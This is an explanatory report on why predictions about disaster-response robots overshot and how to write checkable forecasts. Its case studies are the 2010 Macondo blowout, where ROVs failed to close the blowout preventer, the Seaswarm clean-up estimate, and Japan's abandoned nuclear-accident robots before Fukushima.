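# Why forecasts of robot capability in disaster response overshot, and how to make better ones

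## What disaster robots are, and how to state a forecast about them

Disaster robots are mobile machines sent into places wrecked by an earthquake, flood, explosion or industrial accident, usually because those places are too dangerous or cramped for people. Engineers, officials, companies and journalists have often predicted what these robots would soon be able to do. This report compares those predictions with what the robots did, to help readers judge future predictions.

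The date when robots were first used in disasters depends on what one counts. *Athena* (2026), a paper on a tracked rescue robot, puts the first documented use at Chernobyl in 1986, where robots measured radiation and helped with the clean-up. The roboticist Robin Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* covers 34 incidents beginning in 2001, the year of the World Trade Center collapse, according to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014). The description by its publisher, Penguin Random House, lists the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill among them.

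That spill is the earliest of the three cases that matter most for judging the forecasts. The Macondo well blew out in April 2010, and crews sent underwater robots to close it with its blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting rams on the wellhead meant to seal the well in an emergency. The robots reached the preventer but could not use it to stop the oil.

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. No suitable robot was ready, and the first robots entered the reactor buildings about five weeks later to look around and take measurements.

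The US defence research agency DARPA responded to Fukushima with the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that ran from 2012 to 2015. In the final, each robot had sixty minutes to complete eight tasks (Romay, 2016). Three of the 23 teams finished all eight, according to The Robot Report.

### Kinds of robot and kinds of job

Tracked ground robots run on belts, like small tanks. According to *Athena*, they are very stable and carry more than legged robots but are less agile. They also need a continuous path. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, a survey that runs to early 2018, explains that a legged robot can step over a gap, but its software must first map the ground and find a safe place for each foot. Four-legged robots have since become a regular sight at rescue contests. *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (People's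 Daily Online, 2026) reports that at a Chinese national final in October 2026, they carried heavy loads over muddy, debris-strewn courses, and one went through a heat test in a container that can reach about 140 °C.

Of the robots in that survey, drones were the most ready for real emergencies. Emanuele Gissi, a fire chief in Rome, told Delmerico and colleagues that Italian fire brigades flew more than 2,000 drone missions from 2015 to 2017. He said ground robots had not proved reliable enough for his service to use widely. But drones carry little, fly for only a short time and break easily.

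Remotely operated vehicles (ROVs) do most of the underwater work. A pilot on a ship or on shore controls them through a cable. ROVs get little press attention, but Japanese fire departments owned them more often than any other type of robot, because they let staff without diving training search under water.

Humanoids have two legs and two arms, which suits them to buildings and tools designed for people. Darvish, Penco and colleagues (2023) note in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* that because humanoids look human, society expects them to do a range of tasks that it does not expect of other robots.

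Disaster robots look, measure, carry and manipulate. They send back pictures and measure gas, heat, radiation and the shape of a room. They may carry a fire hose, a sensor or supplies. Manipulating means using an arm or hand to work on objects, such as opening a door, cutting a pipe or turning a valve.

Manipulation is the hardest of these, partly because it includes much of the rest. The robot has to get to the object, see it and measure where it is before touching it. Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues wrote the software that a humanoid used to turn valves in DARPA's contest. Their paper, *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks* (2015), explains what the task involves. The robot must find the valve's position, size and angle, stand where its arms can reach, and move both arms together without tipping over. Errors too small to matter in walking can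 ruin a grasp. In one trial, an operator took an average of 9.3 seconds to mark a valve accurately enough for the robot to walk up to it, and 41.6 seconds to mark it accurately enough for the robot to grasp it.

### Three ways to close a valve

Robots also differ in how much of the work a person does for them in a task such as closing a valve.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance. To turn a valve, for example, the operator drives the robot up to it, watches the video, steers the gripper onto the handle and turns it. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at a German chemical plant. Two weeks after a fire there in November 2024, staff found an explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged reactor. To let in an inert gas as a remedy, somebody had to turn a valve beside the reactor by at least 45 degrees, which could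 itself set off an explosion.

The operators steered a tracked robot through the dark building from more than 200 metres away, using its cameras and lamps. They took about ten minutes to reach the valve, then pulled the lever with a loop of metal rope on an extension that the plant's locksmith shop had made for the purpose. A member of the plant's crisis team helped them identify the right reactor and valve. The team had a module with mapping sensors and assistance software, but it could not withstand the corrosive air and needed a Wi-Fi link that they could not set up over that distance in time, so they removed it and steered the robot manually.

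In supervised autonomy, a person sets the goal and corrects errors, while the robot plans and carries out the movements. In the system that Phillips-Grafflin and colleagues built, the robot sent back a cloud of points measured by laser. The operator dragged a virtual disc or lever onto the points that looked like the valve, set how far to turn it and requested a plan. Software planned each stage (reach, turn, withdraw) in under three seconds on average. The operator watched a preview and approved it, and the robot then carried out the movement. At the contest's trials in 2013, the robot turned a lever valve and a large round one, then lost its balance and fell.

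The team had set out to give the robot more independence but scaled this back. A program that fitted the valve's shape to the laser points often needed several initial guesses, which took longer than placing the shape by hand. Another program, which detected failed movements, was right 88% of the time in tests on a different robot, but an experienced person watching the camera could easily do better. DARPA had also simplified the task by removing the obstacles and setting every valve at the same height, so autonomy was less useful. These comparisons are more than a decade old and concern one team's software, so they are weak evidence about what a robot could do with today's computer vision.

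A person would tell a fully autonomous robot only to stop the leak. The robot would find the right valve, close it, check that the flow had stopped, and try something else if it had not. In 2023, Darvish and colleagues judged that fully autonomous robots were still far from physically competent behaviour, and recommended teleoperation for dangerous sites.

Authors define teleoperation and autonomy differently. Phillips-Grafflin and colleagues call joint-by-joint steering "direct control" and their own method "traded control", and they count both as teleoperation. Under the definitions above, only direct control is teleoperation, and traded control is supervised autonomy. A product labeled "autonomous" can likewise depend on a person who approves each movement.

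Not all responders want more autonomy. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), describes teleoperation as the preferred mode for almost every response task, because time is short, disasters bring surprises, and responders want to see what the robot sees as it happens. A Rotterdam fire-team leader whom Delmerico and colleagues interviewed preferred semi-autonomous robots, which leave the operator some attention for other things, but he too wanted a person in the loop. A forecast that autonomous robots will take over a job will therefore come true only if the robots become able to do it and responders choose to let them.

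### Writing a claim that can be scored

A forecaster first writes down the claim, then collects comparable cases, finds the factor that limited them, scores past forecasts and assigns the claim a probability. The later sections cover the remaining steps in order.

Many well-known statements about robots were never forecasts. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, and goals as what one would like to happen. It says businesses often confuse the two. Discussions of robots also include at least three other kinds of statement. The examples in this table are invented.

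| Kind of statement | Example | What the speaker commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "A robot will close a valve inside a damaged reactor building by the end of 2035; I give it 30%." | An outcome and a date that events can check |
| Programme goal | "We will build a robot that can close a valve in a reactor building." | An aim, with no claim that success is likely |
| Schedule | "Valve trials start in spring 2028." | A working date, if the earlier stages finish on time |
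| Sales promise | "Our robot closes valves in high radiation." | A property of a product, often under conditions the seller chose |
| Public expectation | "Surely they will just send in the robots." | Nothing; perhaps no expert ever said it |

Whether a miss counts as a forecasting error depends on whether the original statement was a forecast, a goal, a schedule or a promise. A funder can sensibly back a goal that has a one-in-five chance of success, and if four out of five such goals fail, that doesn't mean anyone forecast badly. A critic who counts them as failed forecasts makes the experts look worse than they were. An expert who relabels a failed forecast as "only a goal" is hiding an error. Goals, schedules and promises are still useful evidence for a forecaster, who can check how often similar ones were met and how late.

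Public expectation is the hardest to pin down because no particular person states it. CRASAR wrote that the legacy of the first ten years of rescue robotics was that the public expects to see robots at disasters. Satoshi Tadokoro, a Japanese rescue roboticist, told Delmerico and colleagues that rescue workers without contact with researchers may also overestimate or underestimate what robots can do.

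To be checkable, a forecast needs to state the robot, the job, the place, the date, the human help allowed and the test of success. Leaving any of these out makes the forecast easier to defend afterwards. For example, "robots" without a type includes drones, so someone could cite a drone that filmed a roof to defend a forecast that everybody had taken to mean machines inside the building.

The place matters because a contest course is easier than a wreck, and a robot that succeeds on the course may still never be used in a disaster. Gissi and Murphy both told Delmerico and colleagues that real deployment requires a technology readiness level of at least 8. Level 8 on the usual nine-level scale means a complete system that has passed its tests.

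OTexts' *Determining what to forecast* advises choosing the forecast horizon at the start, and for disasters it should be measured from the event. iRevolutions (2015), a blog that summarises Murphy's work, gives an average of 6.5 days before a robot is used at a disaster, because few formal response organisations own one. Given that delay, forecasting that a robot will be used "within two days" is very different from forecasting "within a month", whatever the robot can do.

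Human help is the easiest thing for forecasters to overlook. The German team chose its robot partly because people could carry it up a stairwell it could hardly have driven up. DARPA's trials allowed teams up to three five-minute breaks per task to service their robots by hand, which they could not do beside a melted reactor.

The test of success also needs a standard of comparison. Richard Brogle, a Swiss disaster-relief volunteer, told Delmerico and colleagues that a search robot has to be "better than a dog", which means getting through gaps of about 10 by 10 centimetres. A robot that finds its way through rubble would still fail his test if a dog could have done it sooner.

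The forecast "robots will help at the next nuclear accident" has no date, and almost any robot activity would make it true. Three checkable claims that share the following terms can replace it. The accident must happen at a nuclear power station between 2027 and 2036 and rate level 5 or higher on the international seven-level scale for nuclear events, where Fukushima rated 7. If no such accident happens, the claims go unscored. A ground robot must do what the claim predicts within 30 days of the start of the accident. People may carry the robot to the building and steer it from outside, but nobody may go in to free or repair it.

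1. A robot enters. It travels at least ten metres inside the damaged reactor building, and the plant's owner or the regulator publishes pictures or a log of the run.
2. A robot reports useful data. The first claim comes true, and a robot also sends back images or a dose rate (the radiation received per hour) from a spot where no person has been since the accident began. The owner or the regulator then cites that information in a published decision, such as one to send workers in.
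3. A robot changes the course of the accident. The second claim comes true, and a robot also does physical work in the building, such as closing a valve or connecting a hose. The plant's instruments record the effect: a flow starts or stops, or a temperature or pressure falls.

Each claim includes the one before it, so it cannot be more probable. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeds, then multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of entry is 90%, the chance of useful data after entry is 70%, and the chance of a physical effect after that is 20%. The probability of the third claim is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 13%, even though the first is very likely.

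The line between the second claim and the third is debatable, since information also changes the course of an accident. At Fukushima, readings from robots helped people decide when workers could enter the buildings. The third claim counts only physical work because its effect shows on an instrument, whereas nobody can observe how an accident would have gone without the robot. Lichtenfeld and colleagues write that their robot "likely helped prevent significant damage", and they are right to hedge, because the gas might never have exploded. But anyone can check that the lever moved and that a drone outside the building then filmed a flowmeter showing the inert gas running in.

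## The Gulf of Mexico in 2010: robots sent to close a blown-out well

The Macondo wellhead was on the sea floor, about 1,500 metres down and too deep for divers. BP was drilling the well from the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig owned by the contractor Transocean. A steel pipe called the riser connected the rig to the blowout preventer on the wellhead, and the drill pipe ran down through the riser and the preventer.

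The preventer contained five rams, steel blocks that close across the well. Some seal around the drill pipe without cutting it. Only the blind shear ram could cut the pipe and shut the well completely. The crew could close this ram from the rig, and if that failed there were backups, including one that ROVs could operate.

### What the companies relied on

The ROV backup was a panel of hydraulic ports on the outside of the preventer. An ROV could push a probe called a hot stab into a port and pump in fluid, which would drive the ram shut without the preventer's own control system. Inserting the probe takes a skilled pilot. Tyler Schilling, who ran an ROV manufacturer, told McCulley in *ROVs ahead of the game* that beginners concentrate on getting the tip into the hole and then struggle to line up the rest of the probe.

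Well before the accident, engineers had doubted that an ROV could stop a blowout this way. WEST Engineering Services' *Evaluation of Secondary Intervention Methods in Well Control* (2003), a study for the US offshore regulator, advised against using an ROV on a flowing well unless tests had shown that it could close the ram within the industry's recommended time. An ROV that was not already in the water might arrive after the flow had worn out the rams. An ROV could usually handle only one tool at a time, and it would probably have to return to the surface for the right probe. Some ROV systems also broke down often.

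WEST's engineers therefore recommended ROVs only for securing a well that was not flowing. To close the ram faster, they suggested driving it with pressurised fluid stored on the sea floor instead of the ROV's pump. They also wanted crews to test the ports at the pressures and flow rates an ROV could deliver.

The shear ram might also fail to cut the pipe. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cites a 2002 WEST study in which only three of six rams cut drill pipe under operating conditions. The Deepwater Horizon's own ram had done better, cutting pipe when the rig entered service and again in 2003. Six rams are a small sample, but a forecaster in early 2010 could have started from roughly even odds that the ram would cut the pipe, then lowered them to account for the steps the robot had to complete first.

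According to *Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper by the commission's staff, the only method BP's exploration plan named for stopping a blowout was a relief well, a second well that meets the first deep underground. Experts told the staff that no other accepted method had a high chance of success, although a relief well takes months. Doug Suttles, a BP chief operating officer, expected the drilling to take about 100 days. Anyone who assumed before the accident that robots would quickly stop the oil was therefore expecting more than BP's plan included.

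### Two weeks at the preventer

On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas from the well exploded on the rig and killed 11 people. The crew tried to fire the shear ram from the rig and disconnect from the well, but failed. ROVs began work on the blowout preventer at about 6 p.m. the next day. Billy Stringfellow, a Transocean superintendent, testified that BP had held them back for about 20 hours because it feared that closing the well would force oil and gas into the surrounding rock. The commission's staff thought that the danger of bringing ships close to the burning rig might also explain some of the delay.

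By the morning of 22 April, the pilots were trying to fire the shear ram in three ways. They pumped fluid into it through the hot-stab panel. They also tried to set off the "deadman", an automatic system that should close the ram when the preventer loses electric power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig. An ROV cut the electrical wires to imitate that loss. Finally, they tried to set off the "autoshear", which should close the ram if the rig drifts away and pulls off the top section of the preventer. This breaks a rod and releases the trigger, so an ROV cut the rod at about 7.30 a.m. Crews reported movement on the preventer, but the ram did not seal the well, and the rig sank a few hours later.

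On 23 April, Admiral Mary Landry of the Coast Guard, who was coordinating the federal response, announced that the preventer appeared to have sealed the well. She based this on ROV observations and added that it was "not a guarantee". The Wall Street Journal's headline the next day, "Coast Guard Says Oil Leak Stopped", left out her caution. Also on 23 April, managers from BP, Transocean and two other companies decided not to risk disturbing the preventer. But by mid-afternoon ROVs had found oil leaking from the broken end of the riser, and by the next morning they had found a second leak at a kink above the preventer.

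After a two-day pause, BP resumed the attempts on 25 April with help from Shell, Exxon, Chevron and Anadarko. It still considered the preventer its best chance of closing the well quickly. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP plans relief well to stem oil leak from Macondo well* quotes Suttles as calling this the company's main effort, with four ROVs working on it. The pilots now tried other rams as well as the shear ram. The other rams could not shut the well completely with drill pipe in the way, but they might have reduced the flow.

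For two days of this effort, the response crews pumped fluid into a port that they believed was closing a pipe ram. The port was actually feeding a test ram, which cannot shut in a well. Transocean had converted one of the pipe rams into this test ram in December 2004, at BP's request, and had left the port connected to it, probably through an oversight, when the port should have driven a working pipe ram. The crews found the mistake on 3 May, though according to the draft staff paper, nearly ten days passed before a Transocean representative realised what was wrong. Harry Thierens, the BP vice-president in charge of the work on the preventer, wrote in his notes that he had "lost all faith in this BOP stack plumbing".

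On 5 May the crews tried the pipe rams again and failed. Two days later BP concluded that it had essentially no chance left of closing the preventer.

### Robot faults and equipment faults

The ROVs' clearest weakness was their pumps. Some failed during the early attempts, and the ROVs could not pump fast enough to build up pressure against a leak in the preventer's hydraulics. On 25 April, crews found a leak in the same hydraulic circuit as the shear ram. The robots and the preventer therefore both contributed to the lost pressure, and either stronger pumps or a circuit without leaks might have been enough to prevent it. WEST's proposal to use fluid stored on the sea floor addressed this problem, though a leaking circuit could have drained the stored fluid too.

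The robots did not cause several of the other problems. When a pilot put the hot stab into the mislabelled port, the ROV did what the pilot wanted, and the fluid moved the ram that the port was actually connected to. Poor records wasted those two days. People also decided to wait 20 hours. The delays mattered because oil, gas and sand were wearing down the preventer the whole time.

Even a faultless robot probably could not have closed the well through the preventer. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014), the consultants Engineering Services explain that the shear ram failed to seal because pressure had buckled the drill pipe and pushed it off-centre. Part of the pipe lay outside the cutting blades and kept the ram from closing fully.

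Investigators disagree about what fired the ram. Engineering Services concluded that the deadman probably fired it after the explosion, when fire and heat cut off the preventer's hydraulic supply. BP attributed it to the autoshear, which an ROV set off on 22 April. The commission's lawyers found reason to doubt that the deadman had worked, because tests after the blowout showed a nearly flat battery in one of the preventer's two control units and a faulty valve in the other. The dispute matters less for judging the robots than it seems, because either the deadman fired the ram and it had already jammed before the first ROV arrived, or an ROV successfully triggered it through the autoshear and it then failed to seal.

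The same analysis suggests there were limits to what a faster robot could have achieved. Andy Bowen, an engineer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, expected the oil industry to depend increasingly on autonomous underwater vehicles supervised by people. In *Gulf Oil Spill Highlights the Increasing Dependence on Deep-Sea Robots*, he told Scientific American that a vehicle already stationed on the sea floor might have played "some meaningful role" at Macondo. It could have saved most of a day, but if Engineering Services is right, it would have had only minutes to act before the shear ram jammed, and would have depended on the same leaking hydraulics. Bowen gave no date for his prediction and did not define "meaningful", so nobody can score it.

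### Cutting, fitting and closing

ROVs did much better at jobs that did not depend on the preventer. In early May they helped to stop one of the three leaks, at the end of a broken drill pipe on the sea floor. Crews cut the end of the pipe and lowered a valve weighing more than half a ton. Scientific American reported at the time that the ROVs secured the valve to the pipe and closed it. The manipulation succeeded completely, but according to the commission's staff it did not reduce the amount of oil escaping, because the oil came out of the other leaks instead.

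They also cleared debris from the sea floor and placed buoys to guide a 98-ton steel dome, which BP planned to lower over the largest leak so that a pipe could carry the oil up to a ship. The dome failed on 7 May because gas and cold seawater formed an icy slush that clogged the opening and made the dome float.

BP's forecasts for the dome deserve more criticism than the robots. In a presentation to the US Department of the Interior, the company rated the chance of success "Medium/High". Suttles later told the commission's staff that BP's engineers had put the chance at 50% at best, and outside experts said the industry had widely expected the slush to make the dome fail.

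BP had also publicly predicted that the dome would capture about 85% of the oil. That was reasonable if the flow was no more than 14,000 barrels a day, as BP believed at the time, because the ship above could process up to 15,000. The government later estimated that about 60,000 barrels a day were escaping in early May, so the ship could have handled only a quarter of the oil even without any slush. The largest error was therefore in BP's estimate of the flow rate.

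A smaller device, a four-inch tube, worked better. BP inserted it into the broken end of the riser on 16 May, after two days of attempts and some modifications. Over nine days it collected about 22,000 barrels, less than half a day's flow by the government's later estimate.

In July, with ROVs working at the wellhead, crews removed the damaged riser from the top of the preventer and replaced it with a capping stack, a new set of valves built to close off the well. On 15 July BP shut the valves and the oil stopped, 87 days into the spill. The government declared the well dead on 19 September, 140 days after the first relief-well rig started drilling.

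The same general kind of robot failed to close the old preventer in May and helped to close the new stack in July. This suggests that the state of the equipment on the sea floor limited the mission more than the ROVs' ability to cut, carry and turn things did, although the engineers also had ten more weeks to design equipment and plan each step. The ROVs at Macondo passed the strictest test in the previous section, physical work that changes the course of an accident, but a forecast that they would do so within 30 days would have been wrong.

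### Crowding at the wellhead

Stopping the flow, collecting oil and measuring the leak all required ROVs in the same small area. *Forged in fire* (Hentz, 2020) describes a Woods Hole team that mounted acoustic instruments on an ROV to measure how fast the oil was escaping. The team had 96 hours of working time on the sea floor but spent most of it waiting while other vehicles sawed off parts of the well, hauled away pieces of riser or tried to stop the flow. It got close enough to measure the leak for a total of 15 minutes.

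Those minutes were valuable because nobody had a proven way to measure such a leak, according to *ROVs Used To Determine Macondo Flow Rates* in the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Until 27 May the official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, a twelfth of what was later estimated for early May, and BP had designed its dome without an accurate flow rate. The Woods Hole team also took two pressurised samples directly from the wellhead, which helped chemists predict how the oil would affect the sea.

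Woods Hole also brought Sentry, an autonomous vehicle that swims without a cable. Sentry searched for the underwater oil plume and sent coded messages to its ship, whose crew then moved to take water samples where it had found oil. Sound signals from other submersibles made Sentry harder to operate, and the crew worried that oil skimmers might scoop it up as it surfaced, but it did useful work for weeks. Its job of searching and measuring in open water was much easier for an autonomous robot than working on a damaged preventer.

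Crowding also raises the risk of collisions, especially when most of the vehicles trail cables. In June the Coast Guard said an ROV had struck the cap BP was then using to collect oil. ROV pilots disputed this account, so the incident is weak evidence about how often robots get in each other's way.

The Woods Hole figures are a reason for forecasters to ask how long a robot will have access to its work area. A vehicle that can take a measurement in ten minutes may still have to wait at the site for days if more urgent jobs keep it out of that area.

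### The Seaswarm estimate

In August 2010, after BP had capped the well, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented Seaswarm, a robot for cleaning oil from the sea surface. It was a flat, solar-powered craft about five metres long, with a moving belt of mesh that could absorb up to 20 times its own weight in oil. The researchers estimated that 5,000 of them, working continuously, could clean up a spill the size of BP's in one month, according to the MIT Alumni Association's *Seaswarm*. A Phys.org article, also titled *Seaswarm* (2010), repeats a CNN report that the job would have taken two months and cost $100 million to $200 million. At $20,000 per robot, 5,000 robots would have cost $100 million.

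The government put the whole spill at 4.9 million barrels, which BP considered too high. The estimate of 5,000 robots working for 30 days amounts to 150,000 robot-days, so each robot would have had to remove about 33 barrels a day, or roughly 4.4 tonnes.

Scientific American's *M.I.T.: Oil-absorbing nanotech could have cleaned up Deepwater in one month* reports, using MIT's own figures, that more than 800 ordinary skimmers had collected no more than 3% of the oil. That is at most 184 barrels per skimmer, or about two a day if they worked all 87 days. A Seaswarm robot would have had to collect about 16 times as much oil per day. This comparison overstates the task, because much of the oil never formed a slick that a robot could reach. But even if the robots had to collect only a tenth of the spill, each would have needed to collect about three barrels a day, which is still more than an ordinary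 skimmer managed.

Power was another difficulty. The robot was designed to run on 100 watts and to clean its belt by heating the mesh. Over 24 hours, 100 watts supply about 8.6 megajoules, and warming a kilogram of oil by one degree Celsius takes about 2 kilojoules. A full day's power would have warmed 4.4 tonnes of oil by about one degree, with nothing left to move the craft. A tenth of that oil would have warmed by only about ten degrees. Burning the oil would have supplied heat, but burning 4.4 tonnes a day releases about two megawatts, a very large fire for a small craft to carry.

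The estimate also had little testing behind it. According to the magazine UT3, the researchers tried their first prototype in Boston's Charles River in mid-August and were exhibiting it in Venice by the end of the month. A short river trial can show that the belt floats and turns, but not how quickly thousands of robots would find scattered patches of oil at sea.

The MIT team behind Seaswarm, an autonomous oil-absorbing robot, planned to enter a $1 million clean-up contest run by the X Prize Foundation, as New Atlas reported in *MIT researchers develop autonomous oil-absorbing robot to clean up oil spills*. More than 350 applicants sought a place, and the organisers chose ten finalists. Seaswarm is not on the list of finalists in Hart Energy's *Elastec/American wins prize offshore oil cleanup*. The winner was an oil skimmer, described in National Geographic's *Team Elastec's grooved disk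 oil skimmer*.

NOFI, the Norwegian runner-up, recovered 2,712 gallons a minute in the contest. At that rate, a machine collects in about half a minute what each Seaswarm robot would have needed to remove in a day. Skimmers in the Gulf averaged two barrels a day, which suggests that reaching thick oil was a bigger problem at sea than picking it up.

Cesar Harada, who has said he led the MIT team, left to develop a sailing robot that would tow a long absorbent boom, according to Hackaday's *Protei articulated backward sailing robots clean oil spills* (2011). The MIT Senseable City Lab's project page still describes Seaswarm as a proposal and does not mention its use at any spill.

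The researchers never predicted that anybody would build 5,000 robots, so the fact that nobody did does not prove their estimate wrong. The estimate was a claim about what an untested product could do, closer to a sales promise than to a forecast. But a reader could easily have taken it for a forecast because it gave a number of robots and a deadline.

### US rules after the spill

After the accident, the US regulator issued new drilling safety rules, one of which, McCulley reports, requires every floating rig to keep an ROV and a trained crew at all times. This makes it more likely that a robot is nearby, though a rig's own ROV is of little use once the rig is on fire. A shortage of robots was also not the main problem at Macondo. ROVs had inspected the preventer almost daily before the blowout, and BP had four working on it within days.

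Better testing would address more of what went wrong. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had tested the hot-stab function before installing the preventer, as Transocean's handbook required, but the response crews had to discover the wrong connection themselves. Schilling told McCulley that companies had rarely tested ROVs and subsea equipment together well enough to be confident that the override would work. He said customers now understood the need for such tests and were asking whether ROVs had enough power to operate a preventer. The forensic report on the recovered preventer, published by BSEE, the current US offshore safety regulator, recommends studying how effective ROV interventions are.

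Drew Michel, who chaired the Marine Technology Society's ROV committee, told McCulley that underwater robots could already do more than companies asked of them. He had an interest in saying so. The work on the capping stack supports his claim, but the weak pumps do not.

Schilling's company was meanwhile developing software to insert hot stabs automatically. The pilot would choose a port, and the computer would use a camera on the robot's wrist to steer the vehicle and its arm. He hoped to demonstrate it that May and sell it by the end of the year. The software would make the job easier for inexperienced pilots, but the pilots at Macondo had managed to connect the hot stab and instead lacked pressure, accurate records and a ram that could still seal.

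## Fukushima in 2011: why no suitable robot was ready

The first robot to enter a reactor building at Fukushima Daiichi came from the United States and went in 37 days after the tsunami. At Macondo, by comparison, ROVs were working on the blowout preventer within a day of the explosion.

Many people in Japan had expected the country to have a robot ready, since it had long led the market for factory robots and Honda was famous for Asimo, a walking humanoid. The OSINT Journal's *Domestic robots failed to ride to rescue after No. 1 plant blew* (2012), a repost of a Japan Times article, reports that early in the crisis people wrote to Asimo's Twitter account to ask why it was not helping. Honda answered that Asimo was still in development and that it hoped the robot would help people "someday". No expert seems to have encouraged the public's expectation. Experts told the Japan Times that radiation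 could have damaged the circuits of robots like Asimo.

Japanese roboticists had been more careful. After an earthquake in Iran in December 2003, a colleague asked Satoshi Tadokoro on a mailing list whether Japan's rescue robots had gone to help. Tadokoro replied that they had not, because sending them required an organisation as well as robots, but that he hoped they could go in two years' time. The exchange appears in Tadokoro, Suehiro and colleagues (2004), *レスキューロボット・極限作業ロボットに関する議論*. In 2011, Japan still had no such organisation for nuclear accidents.

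### The robots built after Tokaimura

Japan once had robots for nuclear accidents. On 30 September 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, run by the company JCO, poured too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a chain reaction. The radiation killed two of them. Three Japanese organisations then developed robots for such emergencies, according to *原子力緊急時ロボットの運用方策構築に関する研究*, a doctoral thesis on running these robots (Kawatsuma, 2017). One built two "Monirobo" machines to take measurements outdoors. The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, now part of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), built the RESQ series and one other robot to explore buildings. The Manufacturing Science and Technology Center ordered six robots for physical work indoors.

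The six working robots cost the government ¥3 billion, or about $38 million at the 2011 exchange rate. Sakai (2011), in *Japan's Decline as a Robotics Superpower*, translates two press reports that describe them. Toshiba's SMERT gathered information. Hitachi's SWAN opened and closed valves and sampled cooling water. Mitsubishi's MARS robots worked as a pair, opening doors and carrying loads of up to 50 kilograms on stairs. MENHIR, from the French company Cybernetics, had two arms and could cut pipes. The money had to be spent within one fiscal year, so the makers built the prototypes in about seven months and demonstrated them in March 2001.

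Asahi Shimbun's *Japanese robots long gone before Fukushima accident* reports that the robots could withstand 10 sieverts an hour and that experts rated them highly. Hosoda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2002) designed a robot to handle stairs, doors and valves, and reported in *Development of a robot for disaster prevention in nuclear facilities* that it had performed well in a mock-up nuclear plant.

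The makers then offered their robots to the power companies. A five-member task force, which included executives of Kansai Electric and of Fukushima's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), concluded in December 2002 that there would be few occasions to use them. The members thought that the robots were too slow and had too little range, and that people could still work in a damaged plant. According to Sakai's press reports, the industry also found the remote control unreliable and the robots too big for the tight spaces in a reactor building, and thought it "quicker and easier" to send staff.

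Nobody had budgeted for maintenance. The storage period ran out in March 2006, and the owners gave the robots away. Accounts differ on where each one went, but SWAN ended up in a children's corner at a Sendai science museum, which disabled it for safety. A citizens' group took another robot apart to teach children.

JAEA still had its RESQ robots in 2011, but nobody had maintained them or trained operators. The agency asked the manufacturer for help, but the earthquake had damaged the company's facilities, the original engineer had left, and some parts were no longer on sale (Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama, 2017, *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system*). One Monirobo reached J-Village, the base for the recovery work, but stayed there because such a large, heavy machine might have damaged the temporary power cables and cooling hoses on the ground at the plant.

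Cybernetics also sold a robot of MENHIR's design in Germany, and it was still in service in 2011 with KHG, an emergency organisation that the German nuclear industry had set up in 1977. In 2013 KHG had 24 full-time staff and a budget of about €6 million, so the ¥3 billion that Japan spent on prototypes would have paid for four or five years of KHG's work. Kawatsuma cautions that such teams had hardly ever worked in a real severe accident, so KHG's experience shows that a robot can stay ready for ten years, but not how well it would have done at Fukushima.

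### A forecast about accidents

The task force's opinion of the robots was mostly sound. They were slow, bulky and untried, and Kawatsuma and colleagues write that the RESQ robots would not have suited the conditions at Fukushima even if they had been working. The serious mistakes were the predictions that no severe accident would happen in Japan and that people could go in if one did. An executive who had served on the task force later told Asahi Shimbun, "We did not imagine that serious accidents could take place." He said the members had not thought of Chernobyl as relevant to them. Akio Komori, who managed TEPCO's nuclear division, admitted to the US documentary series Frontline that the company had never imagined a plant losing all its power.

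A rough base rate for severe accidents was available in 2002. The world's power reactors had run for about 10,000 reactor-years, with two severe core accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Japan's roughly 50 reactors would run for about 450 reactor-years over the nine years to 2011, which at the same rate gives a 9% chance of a severe accident. The utilities could have argued for a lower figure, since Chernobyl's design was very different from theirs, but hardly for one low enough to justify making no preparations.

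Better forecasting might not have changed the operators' decision, however. The blog Desdemona Despair quotes Hiroyuki Yoshikawa, a former president of the University of Tokyo, telling The New York Times that the operators rejected robots because having them "would premise an accident" and frighten people. Tadokoro gave a similar account six days after the tsunami in CRASAR's *Word from Japan on robots and Fukushima* (2011). If Yoshikawa and Tadokoro are right, the operators had a reason to call accidents impossible whatever they privately believed.

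The decision also meant that the robots would not improve. Tadokoro told Asahi Shimbun that ten years of practical use would have improved them greatly. Anyone forecasting what a disaster robot will do in ten years therefore needs to ask who will own it, pay for its upkeep and train its operators until then.

### From the tsunami to the first robot

The tsunami's first two waves arrived at 3.27 p.m. and 3.35 p.m. on 11 March 2011. Within minutes the control room for Units 1 and 2 lost power, and the operators could no longer read their instruments, according to TEPCO's *List of Documents concerning the Response Status at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2012). Without cooling, pressure built up in the containment vessel around each reactor. To relieve it, the operators needed to open valves that would vent gas into the atmosphere.

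Those valves normally ran on electricity. The emergency manual had no instructions for venting without power, so workers spent the night studying blueprints, the US radio station WRTI (2012) reported. At 6.50 a.m. on 12 March the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, ordered TEPCO to vent Unit 1, according to Lincoln Daily News (2011).

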